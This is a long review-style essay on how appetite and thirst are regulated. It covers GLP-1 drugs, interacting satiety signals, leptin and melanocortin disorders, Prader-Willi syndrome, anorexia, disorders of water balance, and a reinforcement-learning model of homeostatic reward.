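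The slow regain is hard to reconcile with simple masking. If k returned to 95 kilocalories a day per kilogram lost as soon as the drug had gone, someone 18 kilograms below their old weight would want to eat about 1,700 kilocalories a day more than before treatment. The regain in the STEP 1 extension corresponds to an average surplus of only a few hundred kilocalories a day. People may have resisted their hunger, the body may respond less strongly than Hall estimated, or the defended weight may have fallen and then drifted back up.

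A few studies have found little weight regain, but they do not show that people can usually stop safely. *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists* describes one in which patients reduced their dose gradually, but many never stopped completely. In another, patients followed a low-carbohydrate diet after stopping.

### Is taking a GLP-1 drug sensor tampering?

Semaglutide's level does not depend on what is in the intestine, so the drug counts as tampering at the GLP-1 receptor. Its effect on the whole system is more limited because stomach stretch, CCK and the response of AgRP neurons to nutrients still depend on food. In Hall's model, about half of the usual rise in appetite after weight loss remains. The drug lowers appetite and weakens, but does not remove, its link to energy stores.

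In obesity, appetite does not bring a large fat store back down. A person who takes semaglutide wants to lose fat and avoid illness, and feeling less hungry is a means to that. They can judge the result with scales and blood tests, which do not depend on how hungry they feel. If their hunger disappeared but their health got worse, the treatment would have failed, whereas an agent rewarded only for a measured fall in drive would have succeeded once the reading fell.

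Semaglutide can also suppress an accurate hunger signal. Someone who is already dangerously thin might take it to stop feeling hungry, which would make their energy deficit worse. Approval rules partly guard against this. For example, the FDA approved orforglipron only for adults who have obesity, or who are overweight and have a related illness.

Weakening a signal has risks even when the purpose is health. The FDA warns of kidney injury from fluid loss, and Hall found that people on semaglutide had lost more lean tissue and less fat than the model predicted. Weight alone would not show this, so checking whether the treatment has improved the internal state requires measuring body composition too.

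## Why several satiety signals fail less often than one

An ordinary meal, unlike a dose of semaglutide, changes many satiety signals together, over periods ranging from the second it takes to swallow to the weeks it takes to gain or lose fat. Because the signals overlap, an animal can often recover from an error in one of them during the same meal or over the next few days.

### Direct and indirect controls

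Gerard Smith sorted the influences on meal size into two groups. Direct controls arise when food touches receptors in the mouth, stomach or intestine. Indirect controls are everything else, including what the animal has learned about a flavour, how much fat it carries and the time of year. Williams and Schwartz (2005), in *The melanocortin system as a central integrator of direct and indirect controls*, explain that in this scheme indirect controls make the direct ones stronger or weaker. High leptin, for example, would make the same amount of CCK more filling, but would not end a meal by itself.

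Experiments support this account of leptin. Morton, Blevins and colleagues, in *Leptin action in the forebrain regulates the hindbrain response to satiety signals*, studied Koletsky rats, which have no leptin receptors and become severely obese. The rats ate very large meals, and CCK reduced their eating less than normal. After a virus was used to restore leptin receptors around the arcuate nucleus, CCK activated the brainstem normally and the rats ate smaller meals. Williams and Schwartz report that insulin infused into the brain also strengthens the effect of CCK.

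The two kinds of control depend on different parts of the brain. Grill and Kaplan (2002) describe rats in which surgery had disconnected the brainstem from the forebrain. These rats still responded to taste and to food in the gut, and they stopped eating at something like a normal meal size, but they did not eat more after going without food. Apparently, the brainstem can end a meal using direct controls but cannot adjust meal size to the body's needs without the forebrain.

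### Neurons for pace and neurons for fullness

The vagus nerve carries signals from the gut to the nucleus of the solitary tract in the brainstem. Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, recorded two types of neuron there in awake mice. PRLH neurons are named after prolactin-releasing hormone, and GCG neurons make the brain's own GLP-1. Stimulating either type reduces eating without making mice avoid the food afterwards.

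PRLH neurons responded differently depending on how food reached the stomach. When the researchers pumped in a liquid diet, the neurons' activity began to climb after three or four minutes and peaked at about 16. When mice drank the diet, activity rose within seconds, fell back after each bout of licking and did not build up over the meal. A drug that blocks the CCK receptor abolished the response to fat pumped into the stomach but made no difference when mice drank the fat. Drinking calorie-free sucralose activated the neurons about as strongly as drinking glucose, and in mice that could not taste sweetness, the neurons hardly responded to either. During normal eating, PRLH neurons mostly follow taste, although they can also respond to signals from the gut.

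Ly's group used light to stimulate PRLH neurons only while mice were licking. The average bout shrank from 111 licks to 23, but the number of bouts did not change. Light delivered between bouts had no effect, even with ten times as many flashes. Silencing the neurons during licking made bouts longer. Mice with two identical bottles almost completely stopped drinking from the one paired with stimulation, yet drank as much in total. Ly and colleagues conclude that the neurons slow the pace of eating by making food briefly less pleasant, with little effect on total intake. Mice with only one bottle did drink less during stimulation, but the light may have activated the neurons more strongly than food does.

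The activity of GCG neurons rose over several minutes of drinking and stayed high afterwards, in proportion to how much the mice had consumed. Air pumped into the stomach activated these neurons, but sucralose in the mouth and injected CCK did not, so they seem to respond mainly to stretch. After an hour of GCG stimulation without food, mice drank 0.8 millilitres of liquid diet in the next hour, compared with 2.5 without stimulation. They started fewer bouts, but each bout was as long as usual. Stimulating PRLH neurons beforehand did not reduce later drinking. GCG neurons can therefore shorten a meal and delay the next one, whereas PRLH neurons control how long an animal eats before it pauses.

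Taste seems to dominate in much of this region. Ly, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, imaged individual cells in mice and found that most became steadily more active when food went straight into the stomach. When mice ate the same food by mouth, this build-up disappeared and most cells responded briefly to each contact with food. These brief responses did not require the vagal fibres from the gut, although gut feedback changed how long they lasted. Researchers had instead assumed that gut signals gradually accumulate here until they end the meal. Signals from the mouth may drive most of the region's activity during normal eating, with gut signals taking over when food bypasses the mouth.

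*Deep mining in the dorsal raphe* (Röhrdanz, Wulff and Balueva, 2025) describes mouse midbrain neurons that combine more kinds of signal. They respond to the smell of food, each pellet a mouse takes, food in the stomach and several satiety hormones, and ghrelin silences them. When researchers activated these neurons, mice paused for longer between pellets and ate smaller meals. Alexander Nectow, who led the research, says in Columbia University's *These Neurons Send Order to Stop Eating* that the neurons use all this information to determine when to stop eating. But activating neurons shows only that they can end a meal, and ordinary meals may not depend on them. Researchers once thought CGRP neurons, another brainstem group, ended meals, but *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that mice can end meals normally without them.

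### Sensory-specific satiety

The mouth also helps limit how much an animal eats of any one food. As a person eats a food, it becomes less pleasant, while foods with a different taste or texture keep most of their appeal. This effect, called sensory-specific satiety, explains why someone who wants no more stew may still want pudding. It develops within minutes, before the body has absorbed most of the meal.

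Sensory-specific satiety encourages a mixed diet, which is useful for an animal that needs many nutrients. But it is a poor measure of how much energy a varied meal has supplied, because each new dish is still appealing. *Why We Eat Too Much* reports that variety can increase intake by as much as 29%.

### Combining a fast estimate with a slow one

Two imperfect satiety signals can work better together than either does alone. Suppose a person needs 600 kilocalories and eats 40 a minute. The signal from the mouth is immediate, but this food is richer than it tastes, so the signal registers only 30 of every 40 kilocalories. The signal from the gut is accurate but ten minutes late.

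Using only the mouth, the person would stop when its count reached 600, after eating 800 kilocalories. Using only the gut, they would eat 1,000, because they would eat another 400 during the ten-minute delay. A better method is to use the gut's count for everything eaten more than ten minutes ago and the mouth's count for the rest. After the person has eaten x kilocalories, the combined estimate is:

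(x − 400) + 0.75 × 400 = x − 100

This reaches 600 when x is 700. The person still eats too much, but the mouth's error now affects only the last ten minutes of food. The table gives the calories eaten at three speeds.

| Eating speed | Mouth only | Gut only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kcal per minute | 800 | 800 | 650 |
| 40 kcal per minute | 800 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 120 kcal per minute | 800 | 1,800 | 800 |

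If a person eats r kilocalories a minute, the gut's signal is delayed by d minutes and the mouth registers a fraction b of the calories, then relying on the gut alone leads to overeating by rd kilocalories. Using both signals reduces this to (1 − b)rd. The mouth's signal therefore helps whenever it registers some of the calories, even if it overestimates them. It stops helping only if it at least doubles the true figure, as it might with a very sweet food that contains little energy.

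Combining the mouth and gut signals works better than using the mouth signal alone only if the gut signal arrives before the mouth signal has ended the meal. At 120 kilocalories a minute, the person stops in less than seven minutes, which is too soon for the gut signal to have an effect. Eating more slowly leaves time for the gut signal to correct errors in the mouth signal. Ly and colleagues suggest that PRLH neurons prevent the discomfort of eating too fast. Slowing the meal might also make its size more accurate.

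Conditioned satiety can improve the next meal. If the person learned that the food was filling, and signals from the mouth came to register 35 of every 40 kilocalories, they would stop at 650 kilocalories when eating 40 kilocalories a minute. The brain probably doesn't calculate this so exactly, but signals from the mouth and gut combine in a similar way when an animal drinks.

### Changing the number of meals

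An animal that has eaten too little can also make up for it at later meals. In *Cholecystokinin persistently suppresses meal size but not food intake in free-feeding rats*, West, Fey and Woods (1984) infused CCK into rats' abdomens whenever a computer detected the start of a meal. Over six days, the average meal was at least 44% smaller than before. The rats lost 12.4 grams on the first day, but they ate more often, and by the fourth day their total intake had returned to normal. West, Fey and Woods write that the number of meals rose "by 162% or more", which probably means to 162% of normal, since a rise of 162% would have made the rats eat far more than usual.

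The rats' meals stayed small, so they had not simply become used to CCK. In *Infusion of cholecystokinin between meals into free-feeding rats*, West, Greenwood and colleagues (1987) also infused CCK between meals, in increasing doses, to try to prevent the extra meals. This worked at first, but by the last of the six days the rats had again restored their daily intake.

Gut fullness could explain much of this compensation even if the body did not measure its energy stores. *The homeostatic dynamics of feeding behaviour identify novel mechanisms of anorectic agents* (McGrath, Spreckley and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model built from detailed records of rats' meals. In the model, the gut fills as the rat eats and empties between bouts. A fuller gut makes the rat more likely to end its meal and slower to start another, so it eats again sooner after a small meal. But fullness alone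 should restore intake within hours, whereas the rats given CCK took until the fourth day. Something slower, perhaps their loss of fat, may also have increased their appetite.

Compensation can also work when a satiety signal is missing. CCK reduces eating through the CCK-1 receptor. Mice without this receptor eat larger but fewer meals and have a normal weight, whereas OLETF rats, which also lack it, become obese (Bi and Moran, 2016, *Obesity in the Otsuka Long Evans Tokushima Fatty Rat*).

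Researchers have also removed most of the gut's signals to the brain. Schwartz (1999), in *Gut vagal afferent lesions increase meal size*, reports that rats took larger but fewer meals of a liquid diet after surgeons cut the vagal sensory fibres from their gut. McDougle, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Intact vagal gut‐brain signalling prevents hyperphagia and excessive weight gain*, instead used a toxin that destroys about 80% of the sensory neurons supplying the upper gut.

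| Change | Meal size | Number of meals | Total intake or weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCK at every meal, rats (West, Fey and Woods) | At least 44% smaller | More | Normal intake by day four |
| No CCK-1 receptor, mice (Bi and Moran) | Larger | Fewer | Normal weight |
| No CCK-1 receptor, OLETF rats (Bi and Moran) | About twice normal | Fewer | Overeating and obesity |
| Vagal sensory fibres cut, rats on liquid diet (Schwartz) | Larger | Fewer | Normal intake |
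| Vagal sensory neurons destroyed, rats on chow (McDougle and colleagues) | Smaller | More | Normal intake and weight |
| Vagal sensory neurons destroyed, rats on a high-fat, high-sugar diet (McDougle and colleagues) | Larger | More | Overeating and extra weight gain |

The two vagal experiments gave different results for meal size on ordinary diets, but total intake stayed normal in both. The cause of the difference is unclear because the diets were not the same and the surgery, unlike the toxin, also cuts some of the nerve's motor fibres. Schwartz's rats, like rats with intact nerves, ate less after the researchers put glucose or digested protein into their stomachs. Some information from the gut must therefore reach the brain by another route, perhaps through the blood.

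### When several signals share an error

Extra signals help most when their errors are unrelated. If four signals are each typically wrong by 20% and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by 10%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still typically wrong by about 18%. In the worked example, if the gut signal also missed a quarter of the calories, both signals together would be no better than the mouth signal alone.

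OLETF rats lack CCK-1 receptors, and this single fault impairs two controls on eating. In normal rats, CCK-1 receptors in the gut's nerves help to end meals, and those in the dorsomedial hypothalamus restrain neuropeptide Y, which stimulates appetite. Losing the receptors therefore makes meals larger and also weakens the compensation for larger meals. Mice do not normally have CCK-1 receptors in that part of the brain, which may be why mice that lack the receptor altogether still compensate. Bi and Moran report that reducing neuropeptide Y in the dorsomedial hypothalamus by 40% made OLETF rats eat less and gain weight more slowly.

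Diet can also weaken several satiety signals at once. *Leptin Resistance in Vagal Afferent Neurons Inhibits Cholecystokinin Signaling and Satiation* reports that a low dose of CCK reduced eating in lean rats but not in obese rats, whose vagal neurons no longer responded properly to leptin. Leptin resistance can therefore weaken both a signal of fat stores and a signal that ends meals. In *High-Fat Feeding Impairs Nutrient Sensing and Gut Brain Integration*, researchers injected the amino acid leucine into the brainstem of mice. Adding a dose of CCK too small to work alone reduced eating by a further 25% in mice on a low-fat diet, but had no extra effect in mice fed a high-fat diet for six months.

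Rich foods can make several signals inaccurate at once. A food with more calories per gram provides more energy for the same number of mouthfuls and the same stretch of the stomach, so both signals underestimate the energy eaten. Nutrient sensors in the intestine can correct the error, but a fatty diet weakens their signals too. In McDougle's experiment, normal rats that switched to a high-fat, high-sugar diet overate at first, then after about three weeks cut their calories to the level of rats on chow. Rats without the vagal neurons kept overeating. Losing these neurons had made little difference to the rats' weight on chow, but it mattered on a diet that made the remaining signals less reliable.

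The body also resists losing fat more strongly than gaining it, partly because low leptin has a much stronger effect than high leptin. In people, the direct controls often fail to prevent overeating when more food is available. *Portion Size* cites an analysis in which doubling a portion raised energy intake by an average of 35%, and a workplace study in which people given a high-energy lunch for six months ate more and gained weight. *Mind over platter* argues that people partly decide how much to eat before a meal begins, which would leave satiety signals less influence over its size. *The Rise and Fall of Physiological Theories* (Levitsky, Barre and colleagues, 2022) rejects the idea that human eating is part of a system that regulates energy stores. Portion-size effects alone do not establish this, because people may partly compensate at later meals, but the workplace study suggests that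 they often don't compensate fully.

Two false satiety signals together can also reduce eating even when animals compensate for one. *Behavioural and neurochemical mechanisms underpinning the feeding-suppressive effect of GLP-1/CCK combinatorial therapy* tested a GLP-1 drug and a drug that activates the CCK-1 receptor in lean mice, twice a day for five days. Neither drug alone reduced food intake or weight gain over the five days, but the two together reduced night-time eating and body weight throughout.

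## Disorders in which regulation follows a wrong signal

Rats and mice can often lose one satiety signal and keep a normal weight because other signals compensate. Some human disorders do much more harm because a signal about energy or water is missing, the brain does not receive it, or the part of the brain that acts on it is damaged. The patient's eating or drinking can then be a normal response to a false signal. This explanation fits some disorders well but barely applies to others.

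### Leptin missing from birth

Children who cannot make leptin are intensely hungry and become obese from their first year. Fat makes up 55 to 60% of their body weight, according to Farooqi and O’Rahilly (2026) in *Hypothalamic obesity*. *Management of Childhood Obesity* reports that weight-loss programmes and psychotherapy have not helped patients with this condition.

Leptin injections do help. Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues (2002), in *Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction*, treated three such children for up to four years. Before treatment, one child ate all of a 1,670-kilocalorie test meal, so the researchers switched to 4,400-kilocalorie meals. After two months of leptin, the children ate 45 to 84% less. More than 98% of the weight they lost was fat. Energy expenditure did not measurably change in the two children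 who could be tested, so leptin worked mainly by reducing how much they ate.

The starting dose was chosen to produce only 10% of the blood leptin expected in a child with that much fat. Leptin therefore still signaled far less fat than the children had, yet their appetite fell sharply. This fits the evidence from fasting volunteers that a small increase in leptin has a large effect when the level is very low.

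Injections do not restore normal feedback, because the leptin level depends on the dose rather than on the child's fat. The doctors partly replaced the feedback by raising the dose if a child gained weight over two successive two-month periods. All three children regained fat at times, and their parents noticed their hunger return two to four weeks before the weight gain. Higher doses reduced both again.

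Adults also respond, even after decades without the hormone. *Phenotypic effects of leptin replacement on morbid obesity, diabetes mellitus, hypogonadism* (2004) describes three adults whose average body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) fell from 51.2 to 26.9 over 18 months. One had type 2 diabetes, which went away.

Congenital leptin deficiency is the clearest case of a normal eating response to a false signal. Without leptin, the brain responds as if fat stores were empty, and replacing the hormone largely corrects the eating. But the children studied did not show every response to starvation. Unlike leptin-deficient mice, they had normal levels of the stress hormone cortisol and grew normally. They also lost their appetite during infections, as other children do, so some other influences on appetite still worked.

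### Leptin that the blood test detects but the body cannot use

Some children have plenty of leptin in their blood, but it is faulty. Von Schnurbein, Zorn and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of Congenital Leptin Deficiency*, classified all but one of 148 patients by what was wrong with the hormone.

| Fault | Patients | Leptin in the blood | Effect on the receptor | Treatment with working leptin |
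|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone absent or nearly so | 128 | Very low or undetectable | None | Standard starting dose |
| Hormone inactive | 12 | Often high | Does not bind | Same starting dose |
| Hormone blocks the receptor | 7 | High | Binds but barely activates it | Dose depends on the variant |

The high readings can mislead doctors, because most people with obesity also have high leptin and benefit little from extra leptin. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* describes a brother and sister whose leptin was measurable but inactive. Their eating improved rapidly when they received working leptin. A newer blood test checks whether leptin can bind to its receptor, which would identify the inactive forms but presumably miss the blocking forms, since these bind normally.

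Funcke, Moepps and colleagues (2023), in *Rare Antagonistic Leptin Variants and Severe, Early-Onset Obesity*, treated two unrelated children with blocking forms. Working leptin has to compete with the faulty kind for the same receptors. If the faulty leptin has concentration C, and K is a constant that is smaller for a stronger blocker, the concentration of working leptin needed for a given effect rises by a factor of:

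1 + C / K

In cell experiments, K was about 9.5 nanograms per millilitre for the boy's variant and 38 for the girl's. His blood contained 52 nanograms per millilitre and hers 27, so the formula gives factors of about 6.5 for him and 1.7 for her. He did need a much higher dose than she did. The doctors started him on 0.70 milligrams per kilogram of lean weight and her on 0.15, whereas Farooqi's group had started its patients on about 0.01.

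The boy's hunger score fell from 5.6 to 2.9 out of 10 within 15 days. Over just over three years, his BMI fell from 54.3 to 26.9 and the girl's from 31.6 to 17.6. The doctors could lower both doses during that time, probably in part because the children had less fat and so made less of the blocking hormone.

### Too little fat to make leptin

People with lipodystrophy lack some or all of their fat tissue, so they make little leptin. They eat about 40% more than expected. With few fat cells to hold the surplus, fat collects in the liver and muscles and causes severe insulin resistance and diabetes.

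McDuffie, Riggs and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Exogenous Leptin on Satiety and Satiation in Patients with Lipodystrophy*, gave leptin to eight female patients for four months. Before treatment, the patients ate 2,034 kilocalories after a 12-hour fast before choosing to stop; on leptin, they ate 1,135. The time they took to become hungry enough for a full meal after a standard smaller one rose from 63 minutes to 138. Leptin therefore strengthened both satiation and satiety, although the study compared patients only with themselves.

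Leptin also helps these patients in ways that do not depend on eating less. When researchers kept patients' food intake constant in hospital, two weeks of metreleptin, the manufactured form of the hormone, increased their insulin sensitivity by 32%.

Evidence on long-term use is more limited. Ebihara, Hata and colleagues (2025), in *Postmarketing Surveillance of the Safety and Effectiveness of Metreleptin*, followed patients in Japan. In the ten with data at four months, average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over recent months, had fallen from 7.90% to 6.44%. The improvement appeared to last seven years, but only one patient still had data by then. Of the 48 patients in the safety analysis, seven stopped treatment because it did not work well enough.

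In lipodystrophy, low leptin accurately reflects low body fat. Low fat usually means that the body is short of energy, but these patients have plenty of energy stored in the wrong places. Metreleptin makes the signal less accurate about their fat but makes their eating better suited to their needs. In the lean women who took leptin after heavy exercise, however, the false signal reduced fat that they could not spare.

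### Accurate leptin that the brain does not receive

Leptin reduces appetite by activating POMC neurons in the hypothalamus. These neurons release melanocortins, which activate the melanocortin 4 receptor (MC4R) on other neurons. The AgRP peptide opposes this effect. A fault at any of these steps can cause constant hunger.

People with two faulty copies of the leptin receptor gene usually have the amount of leptin expected for their body fat, but their cells cannot respond to it. *Diagnostic and therapeutic odyssey of two patients* (Zorn, von Schnurbein and colleagues, 2020) describes a girl of 18 and a boy of 14 who had reached BMIs of 67.7 and 55.2 after intensive behavioural therapy had failed. Their weight-loss surgery also had disappointing results.

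More leptin cannot help these patients, but setmelanotide can bypass a faulty leptin receptor or missing POMC by directly activating MC4R, which is further down the signaling pathway. In two trials lasting about a year, 8 of 10 people with POMC deficiency and 5 of 11 with leptin receptor deficiency lost at least 10% of their weight, according to *Updates on Anti-Obesity Medications in Children and Adolescents*. Hunger scores fell by 27.1% in the POMC group and 43.7% in the receptor group.

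Oddly, the group with the larger fall in hunger had fewer people who lost a lot of weight. The review *Setmelanotide* notes that the trials were small and not randomised, and that no validated scale for hunger existed, so the difference may mean little. Leptin also acts on neurons outside the melanocortin chain, and setmelanotide would not replace that action. For POMC deficiency, at least, the benefit can last. *Antiobesity Pharmacotherapy for Patients With Genetic Obesity* lists two patients who were 55.6 and 72.6 kilograms below their starting weight after about seven years.

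Faults in MC4R itself are much more common. Farooqi and O'Rahilly estimate that they affect about 1 in 300 people and 3 to 5% of children with severe obesity. Most carriers have one working copy of the gene, so the signal is weakened rather than lost, and not all of them become obese. No treatment yet targets the faulty receptor, but GLP-1 drugs and gastric bypass surgery reduce these patients' weight, which suggests that other routes to satiety still work.

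People with an MC4R fault have hunger like that of people without leptin, because the last steps of the leptin signaling chain are similarly inactive. They resemble starving people mainly in appetite, since affected children grow faster than usual and have more lean tissue.

### Damage to the hypothalamus

Tumours can damage the hypothalamus, where the brain combines many signals about energy and water. A common cause of this damage is craniopharyngioma, a benign tumour that grows near the pituitary gland. Treating it with surgery or radiotherapy can cause further damage. Many patients then become constantly hungry and gain weight quickly.

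In acquired hypothalamic obesity, fat still releases leptin, so the signal remains accurate, but some of the neurons that should respond to it have been lost. In the TRANSCEND trial, 81 people with the condition took setmelanotide for a year and 39 took a placebo. *Hunger, satiety, and eating behavior after craniopharyngioma* reports that average BMI fell by 16.5% on the drug and rose by 3.3% on the placebo. *Expert meeting report* suggests that the drug can work because the damage is often partial, so some neurons with MC4R, the receptor it activates, survive.

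Patients aged 12 and over also rated their worst daily hunger. The score fell by 2.73 points on setmelanotide and 1.45 on placebo. The placebo group gained weight despite reporting less hunger, so the ratings are an imperfect guide to energy balance. The injury also reduces energy expenditure, according to *Quality of life improvements with setmelanotide treatment in acquired hypothalamic obesity*, so a patient could gain weight even while eating a normal amount.

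Damage further forward can destroy the sensors that detect concentrated blood. Patients then feel no thirst even when dangerously dehydrated. Many also lose vasopressin, so they pass a lot of water in their urine.

Without leptin, which signals ample energy stores, the brain acts as if the body were short of energy, whereas without thirst neurons, which signal a water shortage, it acts as if the body had enough water.

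Treatment replaces the missing regulator with a daily routine in which the patient drinks a set amount, takes a fixed dose of synthetic vasopressin if needed, and weighs themselves every morning. Fat changes slowly, so a sudden loss of a kilogram is mostly water, and the patient drinks more to replace it. Body weight thus serves as a proxy for body water. It gradually becomes inaccurate if the patient gains fat, as many people with hypothalamic damage do, so doctors check blood sodium and reset the target weight.

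### High ghrelin in Prader-Willi syndrome

Prader-Willi syndrome arises when genes that are normally active on the father's copy of chromosome 15 are missing or silent. Affected babies feed poorly, but within several years most develop a hunger so persistent that families lock away food. Ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates appetite, seemed a likely cause of this hunger because its level is usually much higher in people with the syndrome than in others of similar weight.

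High ghrelin may not cause the hunger, since several studies have found it in young children years before the hunger begins. Treatment results are a stronger reason for doubt. Octreotide, a drug that suppresses several hormones, lowered ghrelin for weeks without reducing appetite or weight. A drug that blocks the enzyme that activates ghrelin reduced the active form but did not clearly improve eating behaviour. Livoletide, which imitates part of the inactive form and was meant to oppose the active one, also failed in a trial. High ghrelin might still have affected the brain early in development, but reducing it later has not removed the hunger.

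In March 2025 US regulators approved diazoxide choline, the first drug for the hunger of Prader-Willi syndrome, for patients aged four and over. It opens potassium channels that make cells less active. AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, have these channels, so the drug may quieten them, but nobody has confirmed this in patients. An initial 13-week trial did not meet its main goal. Researchers then randomly assigned 77 long-term users to continue the drug or switch to a placebo for 16 weeks. Food-related behaviour worsened more in those who switched. This suggests that the drug was helping them, although stopping a long treatment might also cause a temporary rebound in hunger.

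A false ghrelin signal is therefore not a good explanation of Prader-Willi syndrome. The fault may lie in the brain circuits that respond to such signals. Farooqi and O'Rahilly cite postmortem studies of patients' brain tissue that found less oxytocin in the hypothalamus and less BDNF, a growth factor that neurons need to develop and maintain their connections. People with faults in the BDNF gene or its receptor can also become severely obese. But postmortem tissue cannot show whether these changes caused the hunger.

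### Accurate signals of starvation in anorexia nervosa

People with anorexia nervosa eat too little to maintain a healthy weight and fear gaining weight. Méquinion, Foldi and Andrews (2020), in *The Ghrelin-AgRP Neuron Nexus in Anorexia Nervosa*, explain that patients' hormones mostly change as in any starving person, with low leptin and high ghrelin. Both signals accurately reflect starvation, yet patients continue to restrict their food.

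One proposed explanation is ghrelin resistance, in which the brain responds too weakly to the hormone. The signal would then be accurate but poorly received, as in people with a faulty leptin receptor. The evidence is indirect, and some studies have found low total ghrelin in patients instead. In a four-week trial with 22 women, the ghrelin-like drug relamorelin sped up stomach emptying but did not clearly increase weight. The trial was too small and short to show whether resistance was the reason.

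Méquinion and colleagues also suggest that hunger may motivate these patients to move instead of eat. Up to 80% exercise excessively, whereas healthy volunteers in the Minnesota semi-starvation experiment became lethargic. In rodents without food, ghrelin and AgRP neurons increase movement, which would normally help the animal find some. A patient who has ruled out eating might respond similarly. Leptin may also be involved, since patients given metreleptin in a few case reports became less restless and their mood improved within days. These reports had no control groups, and leptin could also reduce appetite in someone who urgently needs to eat.

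Neither account requires a false signal about energy stores. The patients' fear of gaining weight and distorted view of their bodies may outweigh the hunger they feel. Treatment therefore usually combines supervised eating with psychotherapy. Recovery can be slow, and in a study that followed inpatients for 25 years, only about 30% were in full remission by the end.

### Drinking too much and keeping too much water

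Some people, most commonly those with schizophrenia and other severe mental illnesses, drink far more water than they need. The kidneys can usually excrete somewhat less than a litre an hour, so drinking faster than that for several hours dilutes the blood and can cause seizures or death.

The false-signal explanation applies to only some of these patients. Many psychiatric drugs dry the mouth, which normally goes with dehydration, so a patient may be responding to a misleading proxy. Others feel thirsty at blood concentrations that would not make most people drink. Some drink because of a delusion, for example that water will cleanse them, and may not be thirsty at all. Their vasopressin is often low, as it should be when the blood is dilute, so at least one of the body's responses to dilution still works. Doctors limit access to water, watch for rapid weight gain during the day and change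 drugs that dry the mouth. Clozapine, an antipsychotic, seems to reduce drinking in some patients, but the evidence is mostly from small studies without control groups.

In the syndrome of inappropriate antidiuresis, excess vasopressin makes the kidneys retain too much of the water a person drinks, although the blood is already dilute. Some lung tumours make vasopressin, and pneumonia, brain injuries and certain drugs can cause the pituitary gland to release too much of it. If a person with 42 litres of body water retains an extra 3 litres and loses no salt, osmolality falls from about 285 to 266 milliosmoles per kilogram, a drop of almost 7% and several times the normal variation.

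The kidneys are responding normally to a false signal. The patients' drinking is harder to explain, because dilute blood should remove thirst, and their blood would not become so dilute if they drank very little. Researchers have found that thirst in these patients begins at a lower blood concentration than in healthy people, so they keep drinking when their blood is already dilute.

The simplest treatment is to drink less. Tolvaptan blocks the vasopressin receptor in the kidney, so the kidney releases water even though vasopressin is still high. Blood sodium rises on the drug but usually falls again after treatment stops if the cause remains. Doctors have to correct long-standing low sodium slowly, because brain cells adapt to it and a rapid return to normal can damage them.

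In a rare inherited disorder, the kidney's vasopressin receptor is permanently active, so patients retain water even though their vasopressin is very low or undetectable. The low level is the correct response to their dilute blood, but their kidneys respond as if it were high. Drugs that block the receptor work poorly against some of the mutations, so patients are usually treated by limiting water intake or taking urea, which draws water out through the kidneys.

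## Homeostatic reward computed from an estimate of what food will do

Patients who lack leptin overeat because their brains underestimate how much energy their bodies have stored. Healthy animals risk a similar mistake at every meal, because they must estimate the value of food before absorbing it. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin included this estimate in their mathematical model of homeostatic reward, which can be used to calculate how an animal should behave when food tastes nourishing but doesn't change its internal state.

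### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), represent the body as a list of numbers, H, with one entry for each regulated variable, such as water or temperature. Another list, H*, holds the setpoints. Drive is the distance between the two lists:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its setpoints. If an outcome, such as a mouthful of food, changes the body by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

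r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The 2014 version requires n > m > 1. For an animal below its setpoints, this makes food more rewarding when the animal is hungrier and less rewarding when it is thirstier. Doubling a deficit also makes it more than twice as bad, so the animal prefers a steady supply of food to a gamble with the same average.

Each reward is the drive before a step minus the drive after it. When the agent adds up its rewards, all the drives in between cancel:

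total reward = D(start) − D(end)

An agent that starts with a drive of 100 can never get more than 100 in total reward, because drive cannot fall below zero. It also gains no net reward by making itself hungry and then eating, because it loses as much by getting hungry as it regains by eating.

The cancellation has a drawback. Any two routes between the same start and end earn the same total, even if one of them takes the animal close to death. Keramati and Gutkin therefore discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes t steps later by γ^t, where γ is less than 1. The total becomes:

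discounted total = D(start) − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Here D₁ is the drive after one step, D₂ the drive after two, and so on. The agent cannot change its starting drive, so it can earn more reward only by making the sum in brackets smaller, which means getting close to the setpoint early and staying there. This proves that seeking reward keeps the body stable. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives the same reward from a more general machine learning problem, in which an agent carries a running total and tries to control where that total ends up.

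The formula also explains why animals act before they have a deficit. Suppose an animal learns from a cue that cold will soon lower its temperature by 2 degrees. If γ is close to 1, its best plan is to shiver until it is 1 degree too warm, so that the cold leaves it 1 degree too cool.

The journal *eLife* published the referees' objections to the 2014 paper, which it had at first rejected. One referee called the argument for discounting "bizarre", because an animal that has reached 45 °C cannot come back, and thought it more plausible that animals discount the future because it is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew their claim to have the only possible explanation. They also added a simulation of 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the setpoint and moved one unit at a time, at first randomly. Over 1,500 trials, none strayed further than 61 units. But no state in the simulation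 could kill an agent, so the result shows only that extremes are unlikely. Another referee pointed out that the proof holds only if one accepts the theory's definitions, and the published abstract includes the phrase "within this framework".

### An estimate in place of the real effect

So far, the reward depends on how the body actually changes. Keramati and Gutkin realized in 2011 that this could not work for food. Digestion can take hours, which is too long for an animal to connect the relief with the action that brought it. Dopamine neurons, however, respond to unexpected food immediately. Animals also seek out saccharin, which relieves no deficit, but show little interest in food infused straight into a vein.

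Their solution was to replace K in the reward with K̂, an estimate that the animal makes from taste, smell and other sensory cues. The body still changes by the true K:

reward: r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

change in the body: new H = H + K

Saccharin has a positive K̂ and a K of zero, so it is rewarding but leaves the animal as hungry as before. Food delivered into a vein has a positive K and a K̂ of zero, so it feeds the animal without rewarding it.

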